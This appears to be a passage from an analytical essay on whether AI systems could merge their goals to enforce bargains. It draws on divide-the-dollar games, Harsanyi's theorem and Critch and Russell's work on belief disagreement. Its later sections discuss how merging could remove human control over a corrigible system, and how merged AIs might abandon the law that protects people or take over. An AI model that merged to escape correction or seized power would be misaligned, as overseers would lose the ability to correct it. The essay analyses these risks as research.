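The damage can be smaller if the third system has some chance of winning. If the fight destroys a fifth of the dollar and the third system wins one time in six, the pair can expect 5/6 of 80 cents, or about 67 cents. Any two systems would get the same from an equal three-way merger, so that merger is just stable.

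But the losses from a fight deter the pair only if they expect one. A third system that would probably lose might surrender for a small payment, and if the pair foresaw this, they would have less to fear from excluding it.

#### Goals that overlap

Systems that care about some of the same things have another reason to include everyone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay about bargaining over the long-run future, describes a hypothetical million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy used for simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as one used for something they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. If everyone pursues only their private goal, each gets a value of 1. If they all spend their galaxies on the shared goal, each gets a value of 1/1,000 from each of the million galaxies, for a total of 1,000.

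When goals overlap this much, excluding people gains little. If a bare majority seized all the galaxies for private use, each member would get about two galaxies, with a value of 2 instead of 1,000.

With only three systems, each would have to care much more about the shared goal. Suppose each system values a dollar spent on the shared goal at *q* times a dollar spent on its own. Spending the whole dollar on the shared goal gives each system *q*, while two systems that exclude the third can take 1/2 each. The shared plan is in the core only if *q* is at least 1/2. If *q* is between 1/3 and 1/2, all three prefer the shared plan to an equal division of the dollar, but two of them can still do better by leaving the third out.

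Systems that share no goals gain much less from trade. Forethought calculates that two parties with linear utility can at most double what each achieves, even if they find a compromise that satisfies both almost perfectly.

Shared goals also create the opposite problem to exclusion, because everyone would prefer to be left out of the deal. A person who kept their own galaxy for private use while the others contributed to the shared goal would get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Forethought finds this surprisingly hard to prevent through voluntary deals, even with very advanced technology. For example, people might change their own values to stop caring about the shared goal, so that they had no reason to contribute. The essay therefore favors a government that can tax everyone, along with a wide distribution of power. It also notes that people who always spend a fixed fraction of their resources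 on each kind of good would not put more into shared goals just because a deal let those resources achieve more.

### AI systems without a separate goal

A weighted sum can merge the goals of AI systems only if each system has a utility function that someone can extract and combine with another. A neural network's goals, as far as it has any, may be spread through billions of numbers that also encode its knowledge and skills. In that case, merging two networks' utility functions may be no easier than merging two people's.

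Merging goals may not require writing them down as a formula. If engineers could isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, a successor system could run both parts and add their scores. But a powerful successor would search for outcomes with very high scores, and might find some that a network had scored highly by mistake. The network that used larger numbers would also dominate the sum unless the parties put the scores on a common scale.

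Dai also replies that AI systems that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit goals, partly because such goals are harder for others to manipulate and make coordination easier. He adds that even without explicit goals, systems could negotiate and design a successor whose values were a compromise. Designing a successor seems the most plausible kind of merger for neural networks, but Harsanyi's theorem is less helpful there because it starts from utility functions.

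Evidence about whether current systems have coherent preferences would help. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues use utility functions to study this in *Utility Engineering*. But a function that accurately describes a system's choices is not necessarily a part of the system that engineers could remove and install in a successor.

### Bargaining over the weights

A merger can enforce a bargain, but the parties still have to reach one. Critch points out that ignoring one party's goal completely can be efficient, so the parties can't choose how to weight their goals by efficiency alone. He suggests comparing each party's result with what it could expect if the talks failed. For two parties, this at least rules out some deals. With three, what player 1 can expect without a three-way merger depends on whether player 2 or player 3 would pair with it, and on what terms. That depends in turn on what players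 2 and 3 could get from each other, so when the core is empty, no player has a settled fallback.

The parties could instead agree on a formula. Peitler and Schlag show that a few further conditions, including equal treatment of the parties, lead to a simple rule. Each party's worst available outcome scores 0, its best scores 1, and the scores are added with equal weight. A second version sets the scale using all possible outcomes, including those not currently available. Neither version can settle divide-the-dollar between systems with linear utility. Each system scores 1 if it receives the whole dollar, so every division has the same total score.

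A rule of this kind also rewards extreme goals. Suppose two systems each value their share of a dollar by its square root. The rule divides the dollar equally, for a total score of about 1.41. Then suppose the first system changes its goal before the talks, so that it scores 1 if it gets at least 80 cents and 0 if it gets less. Giving it 80 cents produces a total of 1.45, while giving it nothing produces 1, so its share rises from 50 cents to 80. It could demand 99 cents in the same way. If both systems did this, the successor could satisfy only one of them.

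Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems and notes that parties may also exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. Inspecting a system's code might expose a false report. But if the system has really adopted the extreme goal, its report is true, and the other party would have to find out when and why the goal changed.

Dai suspects that enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. Large companies, for instance, lose a great deal to shirking and infighting because no one can enforce an agreement to stop. If he is right, AI systems that could enforce their agreements would cooperate far more than people do, even if they bargained no better. This is a good reply when two parties are deciding whether to work together, but it is weaker in divide-the-dollar, where better enforcement also helps two players exclude the third.

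### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be inefficient when the parties disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

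A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot give both of them this expectation. To be efficient, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. In effect, Alice and Bob have bet their influence over the robot on the color of the cake.

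Small disagreements can transfer most of the control to one system over time. Suppose one of two merging systems puts the probability that a price will rise on any given day at 60 per cent, and the other puts it at 50 per cent. If the price rises on 60 days out of 100, their weights move from equality to about 7.5 to 1 in the first system's favour. After 500 days at the same rate, the ratio is over 20,000 to 1. Both accept these terms at the start because each expects its own forecasts to do better.

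The party that loses such a bet will want to renegotiate. Critch and Russell note that their approach could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract once one of them has won. Merging has a clear advantage over a contract here, since the losing system no longer exists to object. If the parties are companies or countries that share an AI system, the loser still exists and can object.

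Critch proves that an efficient plan maximizes a fixed weighted sum of what each party expected at the beginning. The weights appear to shift only when one describes the plan step by step, so the shift doesn't mean that the successor keeps changing its goals. Dai has accordingly suggested that systems might use a decision method that still works after a merger, though he had not worked out the details.

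Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, they might first learn from each other. A system with better information could offer to share it in return for a larger weight, which would give them one more thing to bargain over.

### Systems that people can correct

Some researchers want AI systems to let people shut them down or change their goals, a property they call corrigibility. Dai argues that a corrigible system would have trouble merging with one that wasn't. If people could shut down or alter the merged system, they could stop it from pursuing the other system's goal. If they could not, the corrigible system would have helped to remove their control.

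Two corrigible systems that answer to the same people could still merge, and the owners of different systems could agree to control a successor jointly. A corrigible system could also sign ordinary contracts with its owner's approval. These options keep people involved, but they bring back the separate parties that a merger was meant to eliminate.

Dai worries that systems able to merge would have an advantage over systems that couldn't, so safety methods that prevent merging might lose out in competition. In a game like divide-the-dollar, if two of three systems can merge and the third can't, the third is the obvious one to exclude, much like the player who promised never to join a pair that left somebody out. Its owners might then be tempted to give up control over it, even if they would all prefer a world in which every system was corrigible.

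The advantage is not certain. A critic of Dai's view pointed out that evolution often favors organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating in return. Dai answered that he meant only cooperation with some way to ensure it was mutual.

### Would merged systems need law?

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether robots and people live under a law that both accept. He compared this to having to move to another country, where a person would care much more about safe property, useful goods and people to trade with than about the inhabitants' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, Hanson expects people to be like retirees, who have little to sell and need others to respect their property. He thinks people could live comfortably on what they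 own if the same law that protects them also keeps the peace among robots.

Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson's retirees would then lose their protection, because the robots could drop the law without risking their own dealings. Hanson has pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that designers and competition will explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did and select for the ability to coordinate.

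Secure property rights would remove the instability in divide-the-dollar by changing the game. If each player already owned a third of the dollar and nobody could take it by majority vote, the equal division would be in the core. But Riker's objection to stable rules applies here too, because someone must have a reason to uphold the law. A merged AI system strong enough to take everyone else's property has less reason to uphold it than its members had when they were separate and feared each other.

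Dai's conclusion is strongest if a single merger includes every powerful system. A merged system that faced rivals of similar strength would still need ways to settle disputes with them, and a shared law would be less destructive than war.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks this second situation is more likely as long as people are in charge. In his view, the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, and current systems can't merge at all. He expects this ability to improve gradually, so that people will see power becoming more concentrated and can respond before the harm is extreme. By the time people hand over control, he expects AI systems to coordinate only modestly better than people do. Law, trade and compromise tend to develop among agents of unequal power because even the strong usually fare better with them than by fighting. Some agents already coordinate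 better with each other than with everyone else, and legal systems do not usually collapse as a result.

Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will suddenly become one agent. It is less reassuring about who holds power, because power can shift suddenly even when the ability to coordinate grows gradually. If the rules let any majority of seven equally strong systems take everything, a merger of two or three cannot dictate to the rest, but a merger of four can. A merger of three would be a clear warning to the other four, which might respond by strengthening the law, but could also merge first and take everything themselves.
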